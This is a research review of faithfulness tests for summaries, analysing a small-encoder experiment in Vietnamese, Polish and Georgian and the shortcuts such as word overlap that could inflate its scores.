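# Testing whether language models can tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones

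## Faithful summaries and how they are tested

A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source text states or implies. Even one statement that the source contradicts or does not support makes the summary unfaithful, and much of the literature calls such a statement a hallucination. A faithfulness test measures how well a language model can tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The tester gives the model a source, which may be one paragraph or a long document, with one or more summaries, and records whether the model recognises which are faithful.

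Researchers want these tests because systems that write summaries make mistakes, and a model that can spot the mistakes could filter them out. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to read one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of them. Newer models do far better. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful. The two teams used different articles and labelling rules, so comparing their figures shows only roughly how much models have improved.

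### Faithful and true

Under the strict definition in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022), a reader must be able to infer the contents of a faithful summary from the document alone, though the wording may differ. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts a language model to judge summaries one sentence at a time, allowing paraphrase but rejecting any claim that the source does not directly support or trivially entail.

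A faithful summary can also leave things out, so long as what remains follows from the source, but evaluators can wrongly penalize omissions. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023), that year's ChatGPT rated a short, accurate summary of a football story 1 out of 10 because details were missing. Three human experts had each given the summary full marks.

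Faithfulness is defined only in relation to the source, so a true statement can be unfaithful and a faithful one can be false. In one of Tam and colleagues' articles, a woman fell from Peveril Point. A summary saying she fell from "a cliff" would be unfaithful, even though Peveril Point is technically a cliff, because a reader couldn't learn that from the article. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn small sets of data into sentences. In one set, they deliberately gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. The model Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, but a faithful sentence would have repeated the false date from the data.

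Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the distinction out formally. They study question answering, where a reference answer $R$ plays the part of the source. Split an answer $a$ into separate claims $c$, and write $R \models c$ when the reference gives enough evidence for $c$. Then

$$a \text{ is unfaithful} \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

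$$a \text{ is factually wrong} \iff \text{some } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and untrue}$$

A correct answer that adds a true detail fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factual one. However, the factual rule treats the reference as true. In the battle example, it would mark 1620 as an error because 1620 contradicts the data. Testing for truth therefore requires true sources as well as a good rule.

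Some evidence suggests that models themselves confuse the two standards. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in whether the central claim agrees or conflicts with what models believe. They asked 22 versions of various models for summaries. Every model version was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Kochelka and colleagues looked for the same effect and found that false data lowered faithfulness by only about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

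Much of the disagreement probably comes from the test material, because a model can hardly override a source in favour of a belief it does not have. Zahraei and colleagues found large gaps on subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, but gaps close to zero on political and moral questions where the models held no firm belief. Kochelka and colleagues used local Czech and Slovak facts, and even their best model sorted only 54% of the inputs correctly into factual, altered and invented.

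Both experiments concern writing summaries, but they also matter for tests of whether models can recognise faithful ones. Zahraei and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks use benign sources. If the source is true and the unfaithful summary is false, a model could reject the summary from general knowledge without consulting the source.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses information in the source, and an extrinsic error adds information absent from it. One of their example articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he held it. Another system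 called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. The year 2016, which one system gave for the election, is also extrinsic, even though it is correct.

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), uses the same two terms slightly differently. It defines intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic errors as those the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two sets of definitions usually agree, but they classify a phrase like "former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" differently, because it recombines words from the article into a claim the article neither confirms nor rules out.

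For testing, it is more useful to classify errors by where their material comes from, because this affects how easy they are to notice. An extrinsic error, which adds material from outside the source, tends to bring in words that look out of place, but an intrinsic error, which misrepresents material from the source, may not. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, and died a few weeks after turning 117. A summariser reported that she had died on March 5, 1898, using the article's date of birth as the date of death.

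Researchers disagree about how much background knowledge a summary may add. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary that says a golfer won the Masters when the source mentions only a green jacket.

### Choosing between two summaries, or judging one

Most tests with a right and a wrong answer take one of two forms, and Luo and colleagues tried both on ChatGPT. In the judging format, the model reads an article and one summary and answers yes or no to whether the article supports everything in the summary. In the choosing format, it reads a passage and two summaries and picks the one more consistent with the passage. The wrong option is called the distractor.

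Guessing earns 50% in the choosing format. Scores in the judging format need more care, because many test sets are lopsided. In one of the sets that Luo and colleagues used, 90.6% of the summaries are faithful, so a program that always answered yes would be right 90.6% of the time. They therefore report balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful summaries accepted}}{\text{all faithful summaries}} + \frac{\text{unfaithful summaries rejected}}{\text{all unfaithful summaries}}\right)$$

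The program that always answers yes gets (100% + 0%)/2, which is 50% again.

A model can judge the same summary differently in the two formats. In one example from Luo and colleagues' study, customers on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income, according to the source, but the unfaithful summary left out the words "half of". ChatGPT accepted this summary when it was shown alone, but rejected it and named the missing proportion when it was shown next to the correct version. On 373 such pairs, ChatGPT chose correctly 85.2% of the time, slightly above the 83.9% that human judges had scored in an earlier study. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the difference seems to come from the format as much as from the model, because anyone comparing two nearly identical sentences can see where they differ and check only that spot. A high score for choosing between summaries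 is therefore weak evidence that a model would catch the same error in a summary shown alone.

Testers also write some adversarial options, whose surface cues point to the wrong answer. The term usually refers to wrong answers disguised as right ones, but Chan, Tong and colleagues (2025) also apply it to correct options in *Towards Typologically Aware Rescoring to Mitigate Unfaithfulness in Lower-Resource Languages*. They wrote two faithful and two unfaithful summaries for each source paragraph. Their adversarial faithful summary keeps the content but looks less like the source, because the phrasing and the order of points are changed. Their adversarial distractor keeps the structure and swaps in false words that suit the topic.

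### The systems under test

The smallest systems in these studies are encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder represents a passage's content as numbers and does not generate text. BERT learns by predicting hidden words and whether one sentence really followed another, so a tester can use it to score how well a summary fits after a paragraph. Chan and colleagues trained their encoders from scratch on less than 700 MB of text per language.

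Generative language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting the next word. A tester can ask one of them which summary is faithful, or compute the probability the model assigns to each summary as a continuation of the source. Tam and colleagues used the second method with 23 models and counted an item as correct when the faithful summary got the higher score. This method measures a preference, which may not match the answer the model would give if asked.

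An evaluator is any program or model that scores or labels summaries for faithfulness. Entailment evaluators are based on an older task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The evaluator treats the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. One difficulty, as Huang and colleagues explain, is that most training data for this task has premises of a sentence or two, while sources are much longer.

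Question-answering evaluators check whether the source and the summary give the same answers to questions. Durmus and colleagues' system hides a key phrase in the summary and generates a question that the phrase answers. For example, it might hide the date in "died on March 5, 1898" and generate the question "When did she die?" A second model answers the question from the source, and the summary's score falls if that answer does not match the hidden phrase. Durmus and colleagues found that their scores agreed with human judgements better than the alternatives did. Maynez and colleagues used a similar system of their own and found almost no agreement with human judgements. They suspected that errors in generating and answering the questions had accumulated.

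The third family is generative models prompted to give a verdict, an approach often called "LLM-as-a-judge". *SAUCE* (2026) reports that such judges often miss small contradictions in fluent text, though it does so to argue for a rival method. Kochelka and colleagues give a more direct reason for caution, having found that one judge put the penalty for false data three to four times as high as another did on the same outputs.

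### Word overlap

A much cruder alternative to all of these evaluators is word overlap, the share of a summary's words, or pairs of neighbouring words, that also occur in the source. The best-known related method is *ROUGE* (2004), a software package that counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written summaries.

Neither count can settle whether a summary is faithful. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, use a short source about vaccines that makes this easy to check. Compare two summaries of it:

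- The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2019.
- The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014.

The source gives 2019 as the year of approval and 2014 as the year of the outbreak. If the correct sentence serves as the human-written reference, the false one matches it in 11 of 12 words. All 12 of the false sentence's words and all 11 of its word pairs also occur in the source. A faithful rewording such as "In 2019 the FDA cleared a vaccine against Ebola" shares only 7 of its 9 words and 3 of its 8 word pairs with the source, so overlap ranks it below the false sentence.

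ROUGE scores are also weak indicators of faithfulness in larger samples. Maynez and colleagues measured the rank correlation between automatic scores and human labels of faithfulness, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.20 for ROUGE scores, compared with 0.43 for an entailment evaluator.

Word overlap can still be useful. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short texts about hotels, found that it outperformed most trainable evaluators on material unlike their training data. Durmus and colleagues' annotations suggest why overlap can work. One summariser scored 95 out of 100 for faithfulness on news summaries that stay close to the article's wording, but 61 on a set that demands heavy rephrasing. Systems that copy rarely make mistakes, so overlap and faithfulness tend to rise together across a batch of real summaries, even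 though measuring overlap doesn't check the facts.

This makes a good test score hard to interpret. A model that picks the faithful summary may have compared each claim with the source, but it may also have favoured the summary with more familiar words or used information from outside the source to rule out the distractor.

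## One paragraph, four summaries: an experiment in three languages

The design with two faithful and two unfaithful summaries per paragraph grew out of a proposal for languages with little training data, in which large multilingual models write unfaithful text more often. Chan and colleagues, at Saarland University in Germany, suggested having the large model write several candidate summaries and a small model, trained only on the language of the summaries, pick the most faithful one. Engineers have long used this method, called rescoring or reranking, in speech recognition and machine translation.

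The remedy can only work if a small model can recognise a faithful summary. Chan and colleagues tested only that ability and did not use their models to rerank real summaries. Their short workshop paper is one of 18 in the *Proceedings of the ISCA/ITG Workshop on Diversity in Large Speech and Language Models* (2025).

The experiment used Vietnamese, Polish and Georgian because the three languages build words differently. Vietnamese nouns and verbs take no endings for person, number or gender. Polish and Georgian words have many affixes. A Polish affix often expresses several meanings at once, while a Georgian affix usually expresses one.

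### Building the 80 prompts

The sources are 20 paragraphs from Wikinews, a volunteer-written news site. ChatGPT drafted faithful summaries of them in English, and the researchers edited these by hand to produce four summaries of each paragraph. Their published example is a passage about how advanced organisms need oxygen but some microorganisms do not, such as methanogens, which rely on carbon dioxide and release methane.

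| Version | What it keeps and what it changes | Wording in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain faithful | Keeps content, vocabulary, sentence structure and order of points | Oxygen is "crucial for complex organisms" |
| Reworded faithful (adversarial) | Keeps content, changes phrasing and order | "complex organisms cannot do without oxygen" |
| Off-topic unfaithful | Keeps structure, swaps in false and irrelevant words | "recluses" that "thrive without money, using carbon offsets" |
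| Plausible unfaithful (adversarial) | Keeps structure, swaps in false words that suit the topic | "viruses" that "thrive without water, using carbon monoxide" |

Chan and colleagues paired each faithful summary with each unfaithful one, which gives four pairings per paragraph and 80 prompts in all. Each prompt is the paragraph followed by "In short,", and the model chooses which of the two summaries should come next. Each prompt is worth 1.25 percentage points.

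The experiment tested whether a model picks the faithful summary regardless of its sentence structure, order of points or choice of words. The plain faithful summary has nearly the same structure as the unfaithful summary it is paired with, and the two differ mainly in the swapped words. In pairs that use the reworded faithful summary instead, the unfaithful one is closer to the source in structure.

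The example also fits the definitions only loosely. Even the plain faithful summary paraphrases the source, replacing "essential" with "crucial" and "advanced" with "complex". Each unfaithful summary contains three or four swapped words, and a model needs to notice only one of them. None of the new words appears in the source as printed (Chan and colleagues abridged it), so these are extrinsic errors. If the other 19 paragraphs are similar, the set contains few or no intrinsic errors, such as a date of birth given as a date of death.

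### The models and their training

All the models are BERT-type encoders with 4, 8 or 12 layers. A layer is one round of processing in which the model revises its representation of every word using the other words. Chan and colleagues represented each word with 512 numbers. The smaller of the two original models in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per word.

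The researchers trained each model on a single language, using about 227 million characters of Wikipedia and 467 million characters of news. Training was a single pass through this text and took less than six hours on one graphics processor. The models had no further training on summaries, so any ability they showed on the test came from general exposure to the language.

Every model learned to predict hidden words. In the original BERT recipe, the training program selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model to predict, and hides most of them. Alongside this, each model learned one of two tasks about pairs of sentences or longer segments:

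- In **next-sentence prediction**, the model sees two segments and decides whether the second really followed the first. Half the time it did, and half the time it is a random one from elsewhere in the training text.
- In **sentence-order prediction**, the two segments are always neighbours from the same document. The model decides whether they are in their original order or swapped.

The difference matters for a test of faithfulness because a random sentence from elsewhere is usually about something else, so a model can do well at next-sentence prediction by noticing a change of topic. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), who introduced sentence-order prediction in *ALBERT*, checked this by training otherwise identical models on each task and testing them on both. The next-sentence model scored 90.5% on its own task but 52.0% on sentence order, which is about chance. The sentence-order model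 scored 86.5% on its own task and 78.9% on next-sentence prediction. Lan and colleagues concluded that next-sentence training teaches a model only about shifts of topic. The average score on other language tasks was also slightly higher with sentence-order training (80.1) than with next-sentence training (79.2).

Chan and colleagues made three predictions:

- Sentence-order training would suit Polish and Georgian better than next-sentence training. Languages with many affixes tend to have freer word order, which makes the next sentence harder to predict.
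- Polish and Georgian would need deeper models than Vietnamese.
- Vietnamese would benefit most from measures against overfitting, meaning the memorising of training text. One such measure is dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training. Chan and colleagues also counted a smaller batch size (the number of examples a model processes between updates) as a measure of this kind.

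### Results on the summaries

The table shows the percentage of the 80 prompts that each model answered correctly. The first figure in each cell is for a model trained without dropout, and the second is for one trained with 10% dropout. The batch size is 128 unless the row lists a different size.

| Sentence-level task and depth | Vietnamese | Polish | Georgian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-sentence, 4 layers | 95 / 93.75 | 100 / 100 | 62.5 / 71.25 |
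| Next-sentence, 4 layers, batch size 256 | 88.75 / 88.75 | 100 / 100 | 72.5 / 76.25 |
| Next-sentence, 8 layers | 73.75 / 82.5 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 67.5 |
| Next-sentence, 12 layers | 62.5 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 52.5 / 45 |
| Sentence-order, 4 layers | 65 / 61.25 | 85 / 77.5 | 56.25 / 61.25 |
| Sentence-order, 8 layers | 55 / 25 | 80 / 100 | 35 / 21.25 |
| Sentence-order, 12 layers | 48.75 / 53.75 | 100 / 67.5 | 33.75 / 43.75 |

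Chan and colleagues single out the four-layer next-sentence model with dropout and a batch size of 128 as the best compromise across the languages. It answered 75 of the 80 prompts correctly in Vietnamese, all 80 in Polish and 57 in Georgian, for a mean of 88.33%. The same model with a batch size of 256 has the same mean, with four fewer correct answers in Vietnamese and four more in Georgian.

The predictions mostly failed. Georgian was expected to need deep models, but its average next-sentence score fell from about 67% with 4 layers to 49% with 12. The Vietnamese average fell further, from about 94% to 61%. Sentence-order training lowered the average score in all three languages, by 26 points in Vietnamese, 15 in Polish and 18 in Georgian. The evidence on overfitting is mixed. Dropout raised the Vietnamese and Georgian averages by two or three points, but it helped at some depths and hurt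 at others. The smaller batch size raised Vietnamese scores by 5.6 points and lowered Georgian ones by 7.5.

Chan and colleagues stress that their best setting beat the deeper models by 23.02 points on average. That average includes the sentence-order models, which did badly for a separate reason. The lead is 13 points over the deeper next-sentence models alone, and 5 points over the eight-layer one with the same dropout. The deeper models may also have needed more than one pass through the text, in which case their low scores are weak evidence about the effect of depth.

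Two results in the table are stranger than the ranking of the models. In Polish, all eight next-sentence models scored 100%, whatever their depth, dropout or batch size, so the Polish test cannot show which of them is better. Some of the sentence-order models, meanwhile, scored well below chance. The eight-layer models with dropout got only 17 of 80 prompts right in Georgian and 20 in Vietnamese, while a model that had learned nothing relevant would get about 40. These two must have responded to something that pointed fairly consistently towards the unfaithful summary, and Chan and colleagues do not discuss what it was.

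They also used the same 80 prompts to choose the best setting and to report its score. With 14 settings to choose from, some of the best setting's lead is probably due to luck.

### The same models on other tasks

Three further tasks, also with two options each, were meant to show whether the models are useful more generally. In the knowledge task, the model reads a definition such as "a mammal that has wings" and chooses between "bat" and "laughter". In the entailment task, it reads that the sky was clear this morning, followed by "Therefore", and chooses between rain and no rain. The third task is a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Jane knocks on Susan's door but "she" does not answer, and the model picks Jane or Susan.

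The table shows the best common model's scores. Where a cell has two figures, the paper gives different scores for the same model in different places.

| Task and stated number of prompts | Vietnamese | Polish | Georgian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (80) | 93.75 | 100 | 71.25 |
| Knowledge (90) | 65.56 | 53.33 | 58.62 or 67.82 |
| Entailment (30) | 40 | 93.33 | 50 or 56.67 |
| Pronouns (36) | 57.14 | 42.86 or 45.71 | 48.57 |

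The results have other small inconsistencies. The pronoun scores fit 35 prompts rather than 36, and the Georgian knowledge scores fit 87 rather than 90. The Georgian entailment scores of 45% and 67.5% don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 30. The summary scores all fit 80 prompts, so the main result seems unaffected.

Chan and colleagues conclude that their models generalise well to the other tasks. They cite averages of around 65% over all four tasks, but the summary scores raise those averages considerably. Over the other three tasks, the model in the table averages 57% or 59%, depending on which of the conflicting figures are right. Polish entailment is the one clear success, and the remaining two tasks average 52% or 54%, barely better than guessing.

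This is a reason for caution about the summary scores. The knowledge task may be an unfair comparison, since it requires facts that a small model might never have learned. But the entailment and pronoun prompts, like the summary prompts, contain the information needed to answer them. The Polish model chose the right summary 80 times out of 80, but in the pronoun task it could not reliably tell who had failed to answer the door.

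Results from much larger models also suggest that the summary prompts are easy. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, on answers and summaries written by other models. Its balanced accuracy averaged 80.0% over eight test sets in seven languages. The model judged each text alone, which is harder than comparing two versions, and the languages were different. Even so, a four-layer encoder with no training on summaries is very unlikely to be the better evaluator.

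### What translation may have changed

Chan and colleagues wrote most of their prompts in English, translated them by machine into the three languages and had native speakers correct the results. The facts are therefore the same in every language, but the best score is 100% in Polish, 95% in Vietnamese and 76.25% in Georgian. Some of the difference may come from the translations rather than the languages or the models. The Polish prompts, for instance, had three extra proofreaders.

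Translating the parts of an item separately causes a known problem. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, studied XNLI, a test of entailment in 15 languages. Professional translators had translated its premises and hypotheses independently, so a word that appears in both English sentences can come out as two different words, which lowers the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Models of the time relied heavily on that overlap. When Artetxe and colleagues trained models on English text that had been translated into another language and back, accuracy on test items machine-translated into English rose by as much as 4.6 points on average. Accuracy on items in their original language did not clearly improve, so the training had mainly fitted the models to the quirks of translated text.

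The same thing could have happened to the summaries. In English, the plain faithful summary and its unfaithful counterparts are identical apart from the swapped words. If the program translated each summary separately, it may have phrased the shared parts differently, and the options would then differ in ways unrelated to faithfulness. Chan and colleagues don't mention whether they translated each paragraph together with its four summaries.

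Plain mistranslation is another risk. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined machine-translated tests in European languages and found that models' accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with translation errors, after allowing for how well the models did on the English originals. In one Danish item, "shorter distance" had become "shorter time". An error like that in a faithful summary would make it unfaithful and leave the prompt with no right answer. When Alfano and colleagues translated an English set of labelled summaries, they left out Hindi because the translation was too poor.

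Correction by native speakers should have removed most such errors from the Vietnamese, Polish and Georgian prompts, but the prompts may still not read like text originally written in those languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), by the same team of Thellmann, Stadler and others, notes in its review of earlier work that human correction reduces the effects of machine translation on test scores but does not eliminate them.

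The direction of these effects is hard to predict. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same test items in two translations, one by people and one by a language model. Average accuracy was higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of test and language. On Vietnamese XNLI, accuracy was 14.4 points below English with the human translation but only 5.0 points below with the language model's. Du and colleagues think machine translations are easier because they stay close to the English. But their models were large and multilingual, while those of Chan and colleagues had each learned only one language. Georgian that stays close to English could just as well be harder for a model that knows only Georgian.

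The experiment used one set of prompts and one language of each type, so it can't separate the effect of word structure from the effect of translation. Items written in Georgian from the start would help separate them.

### How the models scored a summary

Testing an encoder requires a rule for choosing between two summaries based on its output. Chan and colleagues do not state their rule, and the two obvious candidates measure different things.

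One is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) tested in *Masked Language Model Scoring*. The tester hides the tokens of a text one at a time, notes the probability the model gives to each hidden token, and adds up the logarithms. For a summary $s$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ after a paragraph $p$, this gives

$$\mathrm{PLL}(s \mid p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid p, s_{\setminus i})$$

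where $s_{\setminus i}$ is the summary with token $i$ hidden. The option with the higher total wins. This rule rewards summaries whose words are easy to predict from the paragraph and from one another. Each extra token lowers the total, so it also favours short summaries unless the tester corrects for length.

*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that the original scoring formula inflates the scores of words that the model splits into several pieces, because when only one piece is hidden, the others help give it away. The corrected formula also hides the later pieces of the word, and it changed results even on tests whose paired sentences are nearly identical. The inflation could affect comparisons between the three languages, because each used a different program for splitting words. The Polish vocabulary has 49,100 entries, the Georgian 29,217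 and the Vietnamese 19,813.

The other candidate uses BERT's sentence-level task, next-sentence prediction, directly. *NSP-BERT* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) applied it to new tasks with few or no training examples. For summaries, we would choose the one that the model scores as more likely to follow the paragraph. That score would mainly measure whether the summary is on the paragraph's topic.

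A sentence-order model has no such output. It can only estimate whether two passages are in the right order, and a summary might well look as if it belongs before the paragraph, since news stories tend to open with the main points. If the more faithful summary looked more like an opening, the model would reject it more often, which would explain scores as low as 21.25%. This is a guess, but if it is right, the poor results come from scoring faithfulness with a judgment about order, and they are weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

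### Other gaps, and what came after

The experiment varies wording and facts separately, but the paper gives only one overall score per model and language, combining all four pairings. Readers therefore can't tell whether the best common model's 23 errors in Georgian were mostly on plausible unfaithful summaries, mostly on reworded faithful ones, or spread evenly.

The experiment also has no simple baselines. Counting shared words would show how well word overlap alone does on these prompts. Running the models on the summaries without the paragraph would show how often they can still identify the unfaithful one, as they might from a sentence about methanogens and carbon offsets. For the knowledge task, Chan and colleagues gave both options the same number of word stems in Polish and Georgian, but they describe no similar precaution for the summaries.

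Chan and colleagues list several limitations besides the lack of real reranking. They tested only BERT-type models and three languages written in alphabets. The models could read at most 256 tokens at once, so the texts had to be short, averaging 150 to 250 tokens in English. Realistic use would need longer texts and a choice among more than two options. They say they used few prompts because translating by hand took a lot of work.

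They suggest next using the models as actual rerankers to compare a large model's candidate summaries two at a time. That would be harder than the test in one way they do not mention. Each test prompt contains exactly one faithful summary, but two real candidates may both be faithful or both contain errors, and a model that only ranks them would still have to pick one.

No such follow-up seems to have appeared by December 2026. The paper doesn't link to the prompts or code, and no later study appears to have used either. When Alfano and colleagues needed multilingual test data a few months later, they used other collections.

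## What a model could score without checking the facts

A model can prefer a faithful summary for reasons unrelated to the facts, such as familiar vocabulary or a smoother sentence. Chan and colleagues ran no baselines to measure how well such shortcuts work on their 80 prompts, but some arithmetic narrows the possibilities. The calculations below are new except where a source is named. They use only the total scores and the one example that Chan and colleagues published.

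### Five ways to choose a summary

Suppose a model follows a single strategy without mistakes and guesses whenever the strategy gives no answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts it would get right, on average, in each pairing.

| Strategy | Plain v. off-topic | Plain v. plausible | Reworded v. off-topic | Reworded v. plausible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing facts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
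| Word overlap | 100 | 100 | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Topical fit | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| World knowledge | 100 | 50 to 100 | 100 | 50 to 100 | 75 to 100 |
| Fluency of the summary alone | 100 | about 50 | 100 | about 50 | about 75 |

A model relying on topical fit would reject whichever summary contains words unrelated to the subject. In the oxygen example, this rules out the summary about recluses and carbon offsets, but viruses and carbon monoxide fit a passage about microbes. The model would get all 40 prompts with an off-topic distractor right and about half of the other 40, for a total of about 60 out of 80.

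A model could use world knowledge to reject false statements, whether or not the source mentions them. Wikinews reports real events, so its faithful summaries should mostly be true, and most of the swapped-in words make a summary false. This strategy fails when a swap produces a true statement. The plausible distractor opens with "water is crucial for complex organisms", which is true but unfaithful because the printed source never mentions water. A well-informed model would still reject that summary because methanogens aren't viruses. If the summary had ended after its first clause, both options would be true and the model would have to guess.

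A model relying on fluency would choose the sentence that reads more naturally, without looking at the source. "Some recluses, like methanogens" is odd in any context. The plausible distractor is less odd, so 50% is only a rough estimate of the model's score on it. The score could be lower when the distractor is compared with the reworded summary, which is two words longer in the example, because a scoring rule that adds up log-probabilities penalises length.

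A real model probably combines strategies, and a combination can score higher than any single strategy. The model could use topic to rule out the off-topic distractors, then use word overlap or general knowledge to choose among the rest. It could therefore score even 100% without ever comparing facts.

### When word overlap picks the right summary

Word overlap should always favour the plain faithful summary over the distractors, because each distractor is a copy of it with some of the source's words missing. The uncertain case is the reworded summary. Let $n$ be the number of words in a summary and $h$ the number of those that also occur in the source. Suppose a distractor is the plain summary with $k$ source words replaced by words absent from the source. Overlap then prefers the distractor to the reworded summary exactly when

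$$\frac{h_{\text{reworded}}}{n_{\text{reworded}}} < \frac{h_{\text{plain}} - k}{n_{\text{plain}}}$$

If this holds for both distractors in every paragraph, overlap gets the reworded pairings wrong and scores 50% overall. If the left side is always larger, overlap scores 100%.

The oxygen example is short enough to count by hand. The table shows how many of each summary's words, nouns and pairs of neighbouring words occur in the printed source. Repeated words count each time, and the phrase "In short," is left out.

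| Summary | All words | Word pairs | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain faithful | 10 of 18 (0.56) | 2 of 17 | 7 of 7 |
| Reworded faithful | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 1 of 19 | 6 of 7 |
| Off-topic unfaithful | 6 of 18 (0.33) | 0 of 17 | 3 of 7 |
| Plausible unfaithful | 6 of 18 (0.33) | 0 of 17 | 3 of 7 |

The faithful summary has the higher overlap in all four pairings, by all three counts. This holds even for the adversarial versions, because the false words lower overlap more than the rewording does. Both distractors lose two instances of "oxygen" and one each of "microorganisms" and "dioxide", so $k$ is 4, while the reworded summary keeps almost every noun.

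One example can't settle the matter for 20 paragraphs, and Chan and colleagues print only 28 words of this one's source, far fewer than their texts usually had. The reworded summary's lead over the plausible distractor, 0.40 to 0.33, is also fragile. One of its matches is accidental, because the "do" in "cannot do without" matches the one in "do not require". If the missing text mentioned water and nothing else changed, the distractor would rise to 8 of 18, or 0.44, and overlap would choose it over the reworded summary. The noun count is more reliable, because the distractor would then match 5 of 7 nouns against the reworded summary's 6.

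The count may also change in translation. Polish nouns change their endings, so oxygen is "tlen" as the subject of a sentence but "tlenu" after the word for "without". A program that looks for identical words would not match the two, though a model that splits words into pieces might.

The inequality also suggests how to write harder items. One way is to change fewer words. If the plain summary replaced only "dioxide" with "monoxide", it would match 9 of 18 words, or 0.50, and would score higher on overlap than the reworded summary. Another way is to build the error from the source's own words, which makes it an intrinsic error, the kind missing from the published example. According to the source, methanogens release methane, so a distractor could end with "using methane instead" rather than "using carbon dioxide instead". It would match 9 of 17 words, or 0.53.

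The other tasks offer some indirect evidence on whether overlap explains the perfect Polish scores. Overlap doesn't help with the published knowledge example, where neither "bat" nor "laughter" occurs in the definition, or with the pronoun example, where both names occur in the context. The best common Polish model scored close to chance on both tasks, which fits a model that relies on overlap. But its high score on entailment doesn't fit that explanation, because overlap doesn't favour the right answer in the printed example ("it did not rain this morning" against "it rained this morning").

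### What the total scores rule out

Even without separate scores for the four pairings, a model's total score limits how many errors it could have made on its hardest pairing. Each pairing has 20 prompts, so a model that made $e$ errors in all made at least $e/4$ of them on its hardest pairing, and at most $e$ or 20, whichever is smaller.

| Model | Errors out of 80 | Correct in the hardest pairing, out of 20 |
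|---|---|---|
| Polish, 100% | 0 | 20 |
| Vietnamese, 95% | 4 | 16 to 19 |
| Georgian, 76.25% | 19 | 1 to 15 |
| Georgian, 71.25% | 23 | 0 to 14 |
| Georgian, 21.25% | 63 | 0 to 4 |

The best Vietnamese model therefore got at least 80% in every pairing. Topical fit alone can't explain this result. A model that only rejected off-topic words would have to guess on 40 prompts and get at least 36 right, which would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. The result also shows that the model handled reworded summaries. If it relied on word overlap, then overlap must favour the faithful summary in nearly all the Vietnamese prompts.

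The limits for the Georgian models are too wide to be much use. The best common model answered 57 prompts correctly, close to the average of 60 expected from judging by topical fit. Its score gives no evidence that it detected anything beyond off-topic words, although it may have.

In Polish, 10 of the 14 settings scored 100%, including two trained on sentence order. Perfect scores rule out guessing, but a model could get them either by comparing facts or by using a shortcut that works on every prompt. Since models of all three depths reached 100%, an easy cue in the Polish text seems more likely to me than a skill that the Vietnamese and Georgian models lacked.

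 The cue could be overlap, or a difference in how well the faithful and unfaithful versions read after translation.

The Georgian score of 21.25% needs a different explanation. A model that ranked each paragraph's four summaries at random would get 17 or fewer of the 80 prompts right only about once in 30,000 tries, so this model systematically preferred the wrong summary. A bias against rewording can't be the whole reason. Even if the model got all 40 prompts with a reworded summary wrong, 23 of its 63 errors would be on the 40 prompts with a plain one. Word overlap can't be the reason either, because it favours the plain summary.

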